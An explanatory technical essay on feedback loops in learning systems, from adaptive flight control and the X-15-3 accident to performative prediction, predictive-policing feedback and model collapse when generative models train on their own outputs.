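Engineers met these problems in practice before they had the proof. Aircraft of the 1950s flew over such a wide range of speeds and heights that no fixed gain suited all of them. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues at MIT proposed to compare the aircraft with a *reference model*, a calculation of how it ought to respond to the pilot. Their *MIT rule* adjusts the gain by gradient descent on the squared error:

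dθ/dt = −k e (∂e/∂θ),

where e is the plant's output minus the model's and k is the learning speed. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, engineers soon found that the rule can be unstable when there is enough phase lag between the measurement of the error and the adjustment of the gain.

Suppose an aircraft's output y follows d²y/dt² + dy/dt + y = θr, where r is the pilot's command and the correct gain is θ = 1. Under a constant command, the model's output and ∂e/∂θ both settle at r. The rule then becomes dθ/dt = −k(y − r)r, and the combined loops are stable only if kr² is below 1. With k = 0.1, the aircraft is stable under a command of 3, but a command of 3.5 produces growing oscillations. Because the learning loop's gain depends on the size of the pilot's command, stability in a test with small commands is little evidence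 of stability under large ones.

In the 1960s several researchers, including the British engineer Patrick Parks, replaced gradient descent with rules derived from a Lyapunov function. In these rules dθ/dt is proportional to the error times another signal, which the designer picks so that the unknown terms cancel, as θ did in the derivation above. By the early 1980s researchers had general proofs of stability for plants with unknown parameters.

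Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT challenged those proofs in 1982 with a simulated plant. The designer believes it follows dy/dt = −y + 2u and wants it to follow dy/dt = −3y + 3r. If the designer's model were right, the controller u = −θy + φr would achieve this exactly at θ = 1 and φ = 1.5. But the simulated plant also contains a fast lag, with transfer function 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which delays slow signals by about 0.13 seconds. With this lag, the feedback loop is stable only up to θ = 17.03, where it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second.

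When Rohrs and colleagues applied the command 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t), the gains drifted until the system became unstable, despite the seemingly ample margin of 17. At that frequency, the extra lag brings the plant's phase lag to 180°, compared with 86° in the designer's model, so the learning rule adjusts the gains in the wrong direction. A constant command with a small sinusoidal disturbance in the measured output also led to instability, but more slowly, through the same kind of drift that the gusts caused.

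The example did not refute any theorem, because the plant violated the theorems' assumptions. It mattered because real machines commonly violate them too. Every real machine has some fast lag that the model omits, and nearly every sensor has some noise.

### Bursts after a long calm

A controller's estimates can also drift while it is working perfectly. Suppose a heater's output is y = bu + c, where the true values are b = 3 and c = 0. To hold y at 6, the controller keeps u at 2. At that setting, b = 1 with c = 4 fits the data as well as the true values do. Measurement noise moves the estimates along the line of pairs that fit, and nothing pulls them back towards the true pair.

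If the controller responds to each error by changing u by −(y − 6)/b̂, where b̂ is its estimate of b, the loop gain is L = −3/b̂. At b̂ = 3 the gain is −1, the best possible value. When b̂ drifts below 1.5, L falls below −2 and the output begins to oscillate. The oscillation varies u, which makes it possible to distinguish b from c in the data, and the estimate returns to 3. The output then settles and the drift restarts. Control engineers call this *bursting*. A long period of steady output is therefore weak evidence of stability while the controller is still learning, because steady output doesn't provide the information needed to keep its estimates correct.

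### Repairs to the learning rule

Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the replies of the 1980s into those that changed the learning rule and those that relied on informative commands, and compare the first group to regularisation in machine learning. The closest parallel is *leakage*, which pulls the gain back towards zero:

dθ/dt = gx² − σθ.

With a = g = 1, σ = 0.01 and one gust every 10 seconds, θ now settles near 2.8 instead of rising forever. In still air, however, θ leaks below 1, where the plant is unstable. The equilibrium has moved from x = 0 to x = 0.1.

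Leakage can also cause bursts without a gust. If the gain starts near 2.4 and no gust arrives, it falls to 1 after about 90 seconds. By then x is so small that, although it grows as the gain keeps falling, the growth isn't visible for about another two minutes. Then x jumps to about 0.7 and drives the gain back up. Later bursts reach about 0.5 and 0.4, at shorter intervals. A little noise would trigger the first burst earlier and make it smaller.

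A *dead zone* stops learning while the error is below a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the gusts in the example no longer raise θ. The designer has to know in advance how large the disturbances can be, and has to accept any error smaller than the threshold.

*Projection* keeps the gain within fixed limits. Hussain and colleagues prove that it keeps the adaptive system in their paper bounded for any bounded command and a class of unmodelled lags, including the one in Rohrs's example. The upper limit has to be high enough to control the worst plant the designer expects and low enough to keep the lagged loop stable. If a may lie anywhere between −2 and 2 and the reference model has a decay rate of 1, the limit must exceed 3. It must also stay below 12.8 for the two 0.1-second delays. The theorem also sets a condition on how gradually the rule slows θ near the limit. It guarantees that signals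 stay bounded, but they may still be large, and the designer has to know something about the lag that the model left out.

The second group of replies keeps the data informative. In the heater example, adding a small wave to u would let the controller estimate b and c separately and stop the drift. A signal is *persistently exciting* if it keeps varying enough to determine every unknown parameter. But the wave also disturbs the temperature the controller is supposed to hold. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 under the name *dual control*. A controller has to probe the plant to learn about it while being cautious enough to control it well.

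None of these changes helps if the plant responds with the opposite sign. In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum, answering a question raised by the control theorist Stephen Morse, showed that a controller can work without the sign being known in advance. In one version the control is u = N(θ)x with N(θ) = θ² cos θ, and θ still rises at the rate x². As θ grows, N swings between positive and negative values of increasing size, so the controller applies one sign, then the other, more strongly each time.

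In one example, the plant is dx/dt = x + bu with b = 1 or −1, starting from x = 1 and θ = 0. The chain rule gives d(x²/2)/dθ = 1 + bN(θ). The swings in N make the integral of the right-hand side fall low enough to bring x² to zero for either sign of b, and θ stops there. For b = 1, x peaks at 2.3 and the controller settles with N = −7.4. For b = −1, x peaks at 7.1 and N ends at 37, although any value above 1 would stabilize the plant. With the lag from the earlier example, which limits the gain to 16.2, that second resting point would be unstable. Nussbaum's method therefore removes the need to know the sign of b, but it relies more heavily on the assumption that the plant has no unmodeled lag.

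### How the MH-96 set its gain

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight but a very strong effect during the return. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the stability system's gains. The third, the X-15-3, carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller from Minneapolis-Honeywell.

The MH-96 converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation, compared it with the measured rate, and multiplied the difference by a variable gain. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), a gain changer raised this gain until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability. A filter picked out oscillations at the loop's natural frequency. Motors turned the gain down when these oscillations exceeded a preset size and turned it up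 when they did not. When the tail surfaces lost nine-tenths of their effect, the gain could rise about tenfold to keep the aircraft's response nearly the same. The system did not need measurements of airspeed or air density, or an accurate model of the aircraft.

This learning loop had negative feedback as long as the filtered signal reflected the true margin of stability. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe two ways this condition could fail. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all contain some oscillation at the filter's frequency, which drove the gain too low. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, and the gain then went too high.

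NASA's engineers had met several of these problems on the ground. Play in the mechanical linkages delayed the fall in gain on re-entry, because small movements were lost before they reached the tail. The designers added a deep filter to avoid shaking the structure at its resonant frequency. The filter's phase lag caused more limit cycles, and they had to lower the whole range of permitted gains. The tail surfaces could move no faster than 26 degrees per second, so they fell behind during a large command in the simulator, and the aircraft no longer followed the model. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in pitch could remove all control in roll. This happened briefly on two flights, with the pitch gain at its maximum.

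The system still had a good record, with only two persistent failures affecting its performance in 65 flights. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, when its higher gain damped oscillations before the air became dense. Elsewhere they rated the two systems about equally. Pilots seldom noticed that the gain was usually not close to its critical value.

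### The last flight of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 on a research flight planned to reach 250,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the sequence of events to the second.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The aircraft leaves the B-52 at 45,000 feet. |
| 10:31:07 | Near 90,000 feet, arcing in the motor of an experiment disturbs the electrical system. |
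| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre and exceeds the specified bank angles. The nose starts to drift to the right. |
| 10:32:51 | Ground control reports the peak, at about 261,000 feet. |
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes direct control of the reaction jets with his left hand. |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin. |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive at 45 degrees. |
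| 10:34:37 | The tail surfaces start to oscillate at their maximum speed. |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up. |

The electrical noise lasted nearly three minutes and, according to Thompson and Welsh, drove the adaptive gains down and slowed their recovery. This would have mattered little in dense air, but near the top of the flight the aircraft steered with small rocket jets. The MH-96 switched these on automatically when the average gain rose above 90% and off when it fell below 60%. This rule normally saved fuel, because a high gain meant thin air. But the noise kept the gain low, so the jets stayed off for most of the time above the atmosphere.

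Nothing in the cockpit indicated to Adams that the jets had been off. Each time he began a scheduled manoeuvre, they had just come back on, and the aircraft responded. The noise also disconnected the pitch and roll servos once, and he re-engaged them within about five seconds. He reported that warning lights for the flight computer and instruments were on, but ground control kept telling him his heading was good.

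When he switched to the left-hand stick, his main attitude instrument was in the less familiar of its two modes. Barshi and colleagues conclude that he steered as if it were in the usual mode. His inputs increased the drift instead of correcting it, and the aircraft was flying sideways as it descended through about 240,000 feet. It then entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

During the spin the gains rose to their maximum because the large commands and rotation rates masked the oscillation that would have lowered them. About ten seconds in, a safety circuit disconnected the yaw damper because it treated any yaw rate above 20 degrees per second as a sign of a broken gyroscope.

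Adams's control inputs and the aircraft's natural stability ended the spin at about 120,000 feet. The air was thickening quickly, so the pitch gain should have come down. It stayed high, and the tail surfaces began to sweep back and forth through 20 degrees at their limit of 26 degrees per second. They could no longer damp the aircraft's motion or follow the pilot's commands in pitch or roll. Adams could have reduced the gain by hand, but he had no indication that it was too high, and the motion was violent. The aircraft broke up at around 60,000 feet, and Adams died.

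### Two accounts of the cause

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Researchers still disagree about how much the adaptation contributed to the accident.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft in all six degrees of freedom, with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of control effectiveness on the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated heading drifted, stayed near 15 degrees for a time, then drifted further. Near the peak of its flight, the aircraft left its planned path and went into a spin, and the adaptive gains went into a limit cycle. They concluded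 that the MH-96's gains, even with adaptation, were inadequate for such a large change in the aircraft.

They then replaced the inner controller with one designed from a Lyapunov function. It adjusts many parameters instead of one gain per axis, starts from a schedule of gains computed for different flight conditions, and allows for the limited travel of the control surfaces. When a surface reaches its limit, changing the gains cannot correct the resulting error, so the learning rule subtracts that error before adjusting the parameters. With this controller, the simulated aircraft completed the flight despite the same failure. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) developed the design further in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*.

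The simulation shows that an 80% loss on one side could have produced a similar accident, but it is much weaker evidence that such a loss caused the real one. Dydek and colleagues worked from a transcript of the radio traffic because they believed no recorded flight data were available, yet Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the flight in 1970. That record shows noise lowering the gains and switching off the jets. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, although the real one did, and the simulated wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive. One simulated failure is far from enough to support the 2008 paper's claim that a modern controller would have flown every X-15 mission safely.

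*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) traces the loss of control to combined failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments that misled the pilot. Jeb Orr, a control engineer who worked on NASA's 2014 review, later reproduced the final oscillation in an analysis for the *Journal of Aircraft* and concluded that adaptation had not caused it. He blamed the controller's compensating filters, whose designers had not allowed for the actuators' rate limits.

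A rate limit adds phase lag only when movements are large. The recorded sweep of 20 degrees at 26 degrees per second takes 0.77 seconds each way. If a controller commands swings of 20 degrees to either side with the same timing, the surface reaches only 10 degrees to either side, and its movement trails the command by 60°. That lag would exceed a 45° phase margin. A loop with a filter designed for small movements can therefore be stable in every gentle test but unstable after a violent disturbance.

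Earlier evidence gives Orr's view some support. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reported a limit cycle, mainly in roll, with the older stability system when its gain was high and the air was dense. That system did not adapt, so an X-15 could have a limit cycle without a learning loop. NASA's engineers had also encountered the filter's phase lag and the rate limit while developing the MH-96, years before the accident.

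Thompson and Welsh took a middle position. They listed several changes that would have prevented the saturation without changing the adaptation, such as faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll. But they held that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because its purpose was to find a safe gain under real conditions.

### Finding the loop that failed

Part of the disagreement arises because the two analyses explain different events. Dydek and colleagues mainly explain how the aircraft left its path, whereas Orr's later analysis concerns the oscillation that destroyed it half a minute after the spin began. That oscillation started after the spin, so it cannot have caused the spin.

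An investigator can study the oscillation with two replays. The first freezes the gain at the value the learning loop had reached and repeats the disturbance. If the oscillation returns, the inner loop can sustain it without further learning. The second replay uses the gain that the learning loop should have chosen. If the oscillation now disappears, the learning loop contributed by choosing the wrong gain, and if it persists, better learning would not have helped. If the oscillation returns in the first replay and disappears in the second, repairing either loop would have prevented the accident.

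The gain changer is harder to rule out as a cause of the trouble earlier in the flight. It lowered the gain in response to noise, and the low gain switched off the jets. Neither step made the inner loop oscillate, so a stability analysis of that loop would have found nothing wrong. The harm arose because the system also used the adaptive gain to measure how thin the air was. A diagram of the loop therefore has to include everything that uses the adapted quantity, as well as everything that changes it.

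NASA later used this idea in its Space Launch System, the rocket for the Artemis Moon programme. An adaptive layer in the rocket's controller multiplies a conventional gain. The multiplier rises with the square of the error, as in the rule at the start of this section, and falls when a filter detects fast oscillation, as in the MH-96. It also leaks back towards 1 and stays between fixed limits. VanZwieten (2017) reports that this layer became part of the standard design in November 2012 and that NASA tested it on a piloted F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) follows its development up to the Artemis I mission. If the adaptive layer does nothing, the conventional controller still flies the rocket, so the rocket depends much less on learning than the X-15-3 did.

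### Adaptive control and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning and adaptive control have long overlapped. Annaswamy and Fradkov point to a 1992 article by Richard Sutton, Andrew Barto and Ronald Williams, *Reinforcement Learning Is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*. Reinforcement learning can find good behaviour for complicated tasks, usually after many trials, mostly in simulation. Adaptive control corrects a few parameters within seconds and often comes with a stability proof, but a designer must specify the right behaviour.

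Annaswamy and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with adaptive control in work published in 2023. Reinforcement learning first trains a policy on a simulated plant. The policy then runs in an outer loop on the real plant, while an adaptive inner loop makes the real plant behave like the simulated one. They tested the combination on a simulated quadrotor landing on a moving platform.

A one-variable version shows what the inner loop adds. Suppose a policy learned u = −3x on the simulated plant dx/dt = x + u, so that x falls at the rate 2x. The real plant has lost three-quarters of its control effectiveness and follows dx/dt = x + 0.25u. Under the same policy x grows. The adaptive layer multiplies the policy's output by θ, which starts at 1, and compares x with the simulated value xₘ. With e = x − xₘ, its learning rule is

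dθ/dt = 3gex.

The Lyapunov function V = e²/2 + (θ − 4)²/(8g) then falls at the rate 2e², so the real plant comes to follow the simulated one. The policy never changes, and the adaptive layer requires no information about how much effectiveness the plant has lost.

Another approach trains the adaptation as well. In *Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2021), Kumar and colleagues taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk using a policy that also received a summary of conditions such as friction and payload. They then trained a second network to estimate that summary from the robot's recent movements. On a real robot, the two networks adjusted to new ground within fractions of a second with all their weights frozen. The weights therefore can't drift, and the learning loop's state is only the estimate and the recent history. But no Lyapunov function covers the two networks, and the evidence for their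 stability comes from trials.

The proof for the adaptive layer also has a gap, because it assumes the actuator can deliver any input the controller commands. Suppose u must stay between −1 and 1. In the damaged plant, dx/dt is then at least x − 0.25, so once x passes 0.25 it grows whatever the controller does. The error keeps raising θ, but higher values have no effect once u reaches its limit.

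## Models retrained on data they have influenced

Training data can change in response to a model, whereas an aircraft obeys the same physical laws whatever its controller has learned. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains the model, the new data include defaults that the old model helped to cause. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome.

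Retraining from scratch is a replacing loop, because the old model survives only in the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this loop converges to a single equilibrium whenever

ε < γ/β.

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data, the furthest they can move when the model's parameters move by 1. The distance between two sets of data is the *earth mover's distance*, the least average distance that the points of one set must travel to become the other.
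- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss, a lower limit on its curvature in every direction and for every data point.
- β is the *smoothness* of the loss, an upper limit on how fast its slope changes when either the parameters or a data point moves.

The condition keeps the loop gain below one in size. If the parameters move by 1, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss at the old minimum by at most βε. The slope increases by at least γ per unit of parameter movement, so the new minimum is at most βε/γ from the old one, and this ratio is the upper bound on the size of the loop gain.

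### Settling at the wrong value

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 loans would default if the bank ignored its model, and that each predicted default per 1,000 adds e more. The model predicts a single default rate θ and has the loss ½(y − θ)², where y is the observed rate. The slope changes by 1 for each unit of θ or y, so γ = β = 1, and ε is the size of e. Each new model predicts the rate that the last one produced:

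θ(t+1) = 10 + e θ(t).

This is the earlier replacing loop with L = e and u = 10. The first model learns from loans that no model has influenced, so it predicts 10. With e = 0.5, for example, successive models predict 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8 and 19.4.

| e | Resting value (defaults per 1,000) | Rounds to come within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 43 |
| 1.1 | none | never |
| −0.5 | 6.67 | 6 |

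A negative e could arise if the bank offered easier terms to borrowers in trouble. At e = 1.1, the prediction climbs for about 25 rounds, until every loan defaults.

At e = 0.9 the loop is stable and settles at 100 defaults per 1,000 loans, ten times the uninfluenced rate. The model's predictions then match the defaults the bank observes, so checking their accuracy doesn't reveal a problem. To detect the influence, the bank would have to set the interest rate on some randomly chosen loans without using the model.

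The theorem uses only the size of the response, so it does not guarantee convergence at e = −1.5 either. As in the earlier replacing loops, gradual updating would stabilise retraining at e = −1.5 but not at e = 1.1. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that once ε reaches γ/β, learners that take one gradient step per round can fail to converge whatever step sizes they use.

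The theorem's guarantee disappears if any of its assumptions fails, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns. If the outcome is 1 whenever θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise, an arbitrarily small change in the model can reverse the data, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If the loss is linear, and so has no curvature, the best θ can jump from one end of its permitted range to the other even when the data barely respond. Neural networks fail the convexity assumption, although *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some non-convex losses under a different assumption about how the data respond.

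A system may still be stable well beyond the limit. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 people's records from a public credit dataset. Applicants responded to each new model by shifting three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could shift these features only a little, and diverged when they could shift them a lot. When the lender took just one gradient step per round, none of the settings met the corresponding condition, yet the loop converged at low sensitivities. The researchers chose how strongly the applicants responded, so the experiment does not measure how sensitive real borrowers are.

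### Stable models and best models

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged, and *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it brings about. In the bank example the stable and optimal models are the same, but usually they differ.

A model predicts repayment rates of 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ for two equally large groups of borrowers. The true rates depend on the predictions and are 0.5 + (0.2 + 0.2θ) and 0.5 − (0.2 + 0.2θ). Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the model correctly predicts 75% and 25%. The average squared error against individual outcomes is lowest at θ = 0.33, where the model predicts 83% and 17% although the true rates are 77% and 23%. The exaggerated predictions push the groups' rates further apart, and repayment is easier to predict when the rates are closer to 0% or 100%. The loss measures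 only prediction error, so a lower loss does not mean that borrowers are better off.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if the data respond weakly to the model and the loss changes slowly with the data. Without those limits, retraining can settle on the worst model available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs such cases for ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which retraining still converges. Suppose θ units of advertising cost a shop ½θ² and bring in θz, where z is demand. Demand is 0.8 times the last round's advertising. If the shop treats demand as fixed, its best choice is θ = z, so it cuts advertising by a fifth every round, toward zero. Holding advertising steady at θ earns 0.3θ² per round, so zero is the least profitable steady level.

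### Data from the places a model selects

A model can also influence its data by affecting which behaviour is recorded, even if it changes no one's behaviour. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this loop in software that uses crime records to choose where to send patrols. The patrols then add to those records.

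In their simplest model, an urn contains red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day the police draw a ball, return it, and send their only officer to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of that colour.

With equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Nothing pulls the share back to 50%, so early random draws have a permanent effect. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, every patrol eventually goes to the second district. A visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball, and the extra balls bring more visits, until no visits to the first district remain to correct the estimate.

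The runaway can take a very long time. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the second district, following the average trend, would take roughly 800 years to have twice as many balls as the first. Chance matters more in the early years, because even with equal rates it would typically move the final split about 11 percentage points away from even. A system that forgets old records can run away sooner, because the weight of each new record doesn't shrink as more are added.

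Ensign and colleagues simulated forgetting in an urn model by removing each ball with a probability of 1% a day. They used estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, with 3.69 incidents a day in one district and 2.82 in another. Matching patrols to crime would send 56.7% of them to the first district, but in the simulation all of them eventually went there.

Reports from residents do not depend on where the patrols go, so they help stabilize the loop. If both reports and discoveries reflect the true crime rates, the paper's formula gives the following final shares for the same two districts.

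| Weight of residents' reports | Patrols sent to the first district |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 56.7% |

Reweighting the discoveries removes the reinforcement. If crime is equal in both districts but 90% of patrols go to the first, that district produces nine times as many discoveries. Discarding 90% of the first district's discoveries and 10% of the second's leaves equal numbers, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. Dividing each record's weight by the probability of a patrol in its district has the same effect without discarding any records. With either method, the average mix of new records depends only on the crime rates, so the old imbalance fades as new records accumulate.

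The team then applied the discarding rule to PredPol, a commercial policing program, in 300 simulated one-year runs. Without the rule, the share of patrols varied widely between runs and did not converge to the crime rates. With it, the share still fluctuated, but around the correct value. The rule also slows recovery from an extreme imbalance, because it keeps only about 2% of the discoveries when 99% of patrols go to one of two districts with equal crime rates. If officers find more crime in one district for reasons other than the crime rate, such as stopping more people there, the rule preserves that bias.

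A recommender has the same structure, because people mostly rate or buy what it shows them. Perdomo and colleagues list recommenders among performative systems but do not measure the effect in a deployed one. Theory cannot determine whether the feedback is positive or negative, because repeated recommendations may strengthen a taste or exhaust it. A company could measure the loop's gain by giving a random group of users recommendations made without the latest model, then comparing their later choices with those of other users. If it also records how likely each item was to be shown, it can reweight its data as in the policing example.

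### A model fitted to its own samples

A generative model can supply its own training data directly. A simple example starts with a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each round draws 100 samples from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and discards the old one.

The standard maximum-likelihood fit averages the squared distances from the samples' own mean. That mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the fit underestimates the variance by 1% on average. After 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. This shrinkage affects rare events most. At that variance, the probability of a value more than three original standard deviations from the mean is one in 1.4 million, down from one in 370.

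Dividing by 99 instead of 100 keeps the expected variance at 1 in every generation but does not prevent collapse. Half of all runs still fall below about 0.36 after 100 generations and below 0.00004 after 1,000. Sampling error changes the variance by around 14% per generation, and a rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves a net loss of 2%. A few runs with an enormous variance keep the average at 1. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance with this correction converges to zero with probability one.

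Here, *model collapse* is convergence rather than runaway, and the loop settles on a model that produces the same output every time. Convergence can be slow, because fitting a model to n samples reduces the expected variance by only a fraction 1/n per generation. With a million samples, the expected variance would take a million generations to fall to 37% of its initial value. In large systems, errors that do not shrink with the number of samples are therefore likely to matter more than sampling error. Such errors can arise when a model is too simple for its data, or when its users generate text in a way that favours likely words.

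### Real data as an anchor

Now let each of the 100 samples have a chance r of coming from the original distribution. If the current model has variance v and its mean has wandered a distance m from the true one, the next expected variance is

0.99 × (r + (1 − r)v + r(1 − r)m²).

The first term does not depend on the model. It acts like the outside input u in the earlier replacing loops and keeps the resting value above zero. The mean is now also pulled towards its correct value.

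| Real share r | Expected variance at rest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.99 |

Shumailov and colleagues observed a similar effect in Meta's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next generation on that, and continued for nine generations. Training on the real articles had cut *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on no real data, perplexity rose by about 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

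The models also trained for five passes through the data in one condition and ten in the other, so the real data may not explain all of the difference in results. The models generated text by *beam search*, which searches for highly probable continuations. This makes the output less varied even when the model is accurate, and probably made the collapse faster than it would have been with ordinary sampling.

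Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, give a general condition for stability. Let λ be the number of synthetic samples per real one. If the model can represent the data exactly and starts close to the best fit, each retraining multiplies a small deviation from that fit by at most λ/(1 − λ). Deviations therefore shrink when λ is below ½, meaning that synthetic data make up less than a third of the total. If the model can't represent the data exactly, the limit on λ is lower.

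The theorem's condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. For the bell curve with unlimited samples, the multiplier of the mean is exactly λ/(1 + λ). This is 0.5 at λ = 1, so the mean still converges there, although the theorem gives no guarantee. With limited samples, Bertrand and colleagues prove only that the model stays near the best fit with high probability.

Bertrand and colleagues tested image generators on CIFAR-10 and on 70,000 small photographs of faces. In each round, they continued training from the previous weights on all the real images plus a set proportion of generated ones. Every model deteriorated when trained on generated images alone. With real images included, one type of diffusion model remained stable on CIFAR-10 at every ratio up to one generated image per real image. On the faces, it was stable only with fewer than one generated image for every two real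 ones. An earlier study by Alemohammad and colleagues had concluded that the loop needs fresh real data in every round. Bertrand and colleagues found that a fixed set of real data can be enough if the first model is good and the set remains a large enough share of the training data.

### Replacing data and accumulating data

Developers usually keep their old data when they collect more. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared keeping old data with replacing it. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, then used each model to write a new collection of the same size. They trained the next model from scratch on either the new collection alone or all the data so far. The table gives the loss on the original kind of text, where lower is better. *Temperature* controls the variety of the generated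 text, and a low setting favours the most likely words.

| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulated data | Fourth, replaced data | Tenth, replaced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

Models trained on accumulated data also had more data and more training steps. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers replaced the old data with a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. The fourth GPT-2 model then had a loss of 2.18, lower than the earlier 2.39 but still higher than the first model's. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the original stories, which counted as "real" data in this experiment only because the loop could not alter them.

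A sequence of linear regressions, each trained on the previous model's predictions plus fresh noise, shows why the two practices differ. The expected error after n models, as a multiple of the first model's error, is as follows.

| Models n | Replaced data | Replaced, with a growing synthetic set | Accumulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
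| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

By the nth model, the newest batch makes up 1/n of the data, so its noise adds 1/n² to the squared error. The accumulated squared error is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

When data accumulate, the nth model's fit equals the previous fit plus fresh noise divided by n. The error stays limited because later noise counts for less, but existing errors are carried forward with a multiplier of exactly one and are not corrected towards the truth. Accumulation works less well against a bias that has the same sign each time. If every generation adds a bias b, the total after 100 models is 99b with replaced data and about 4.2b with accumulated data, and both totals keep growing without limit.

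A fixed share r of real data pulls the model back and holds the same bias at b(1 − r)/r. This is b when half the data is real and 9b when a tenth is. With accumulated data, the bias would take about 12,000 generations to reach 9b, so accumulation can be the better choice for any realistic number of generations, even though only the fixed share gives a stable equilibrium.

Other models gave less uniform results. When data accumulated, the loss of a diffusion model trained on the shapes of drug molecules stayed roughly constant over eight rounds. For a variational autoencoder, a type of image model, trained on celebrity faces, accumulation slowed the deterioration but did not stop it, and glasses and accessories became rarer in the generated faces. Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a repeated bias would produce a slow decline of this kind.

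They also reinterpret an experiment in which Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face generator on accumulated data. Alemohammad's group had concluded that keeping the original data only delays degradation, but the error in their plot levels off. Martínez and colleagues did see rapid deterioration when each round added a batch of synthetic data twice the size of the existing dataset. The newest batch was then always two-thirds of the total, so accumulation could no longer dilute a repeated bias.

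### Filters and human choices

People rarely publish everything a model produces. Selection changes the loop because it brings in information from outside the model. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and a checker accepts correct answers twice as often as wrong ones. If each new model reproduces the proportion in its training data, the odds of a correct answer double every round, and accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89%. If the checker prefers fluent mistakes and accepts wrong answers twice as often, accuracy falls to 33%, 20% and 11%. The positive feedback is equally strong in both cases, and the checker determines its direction. (A model that rewards its own answers has to act as its own checker.)

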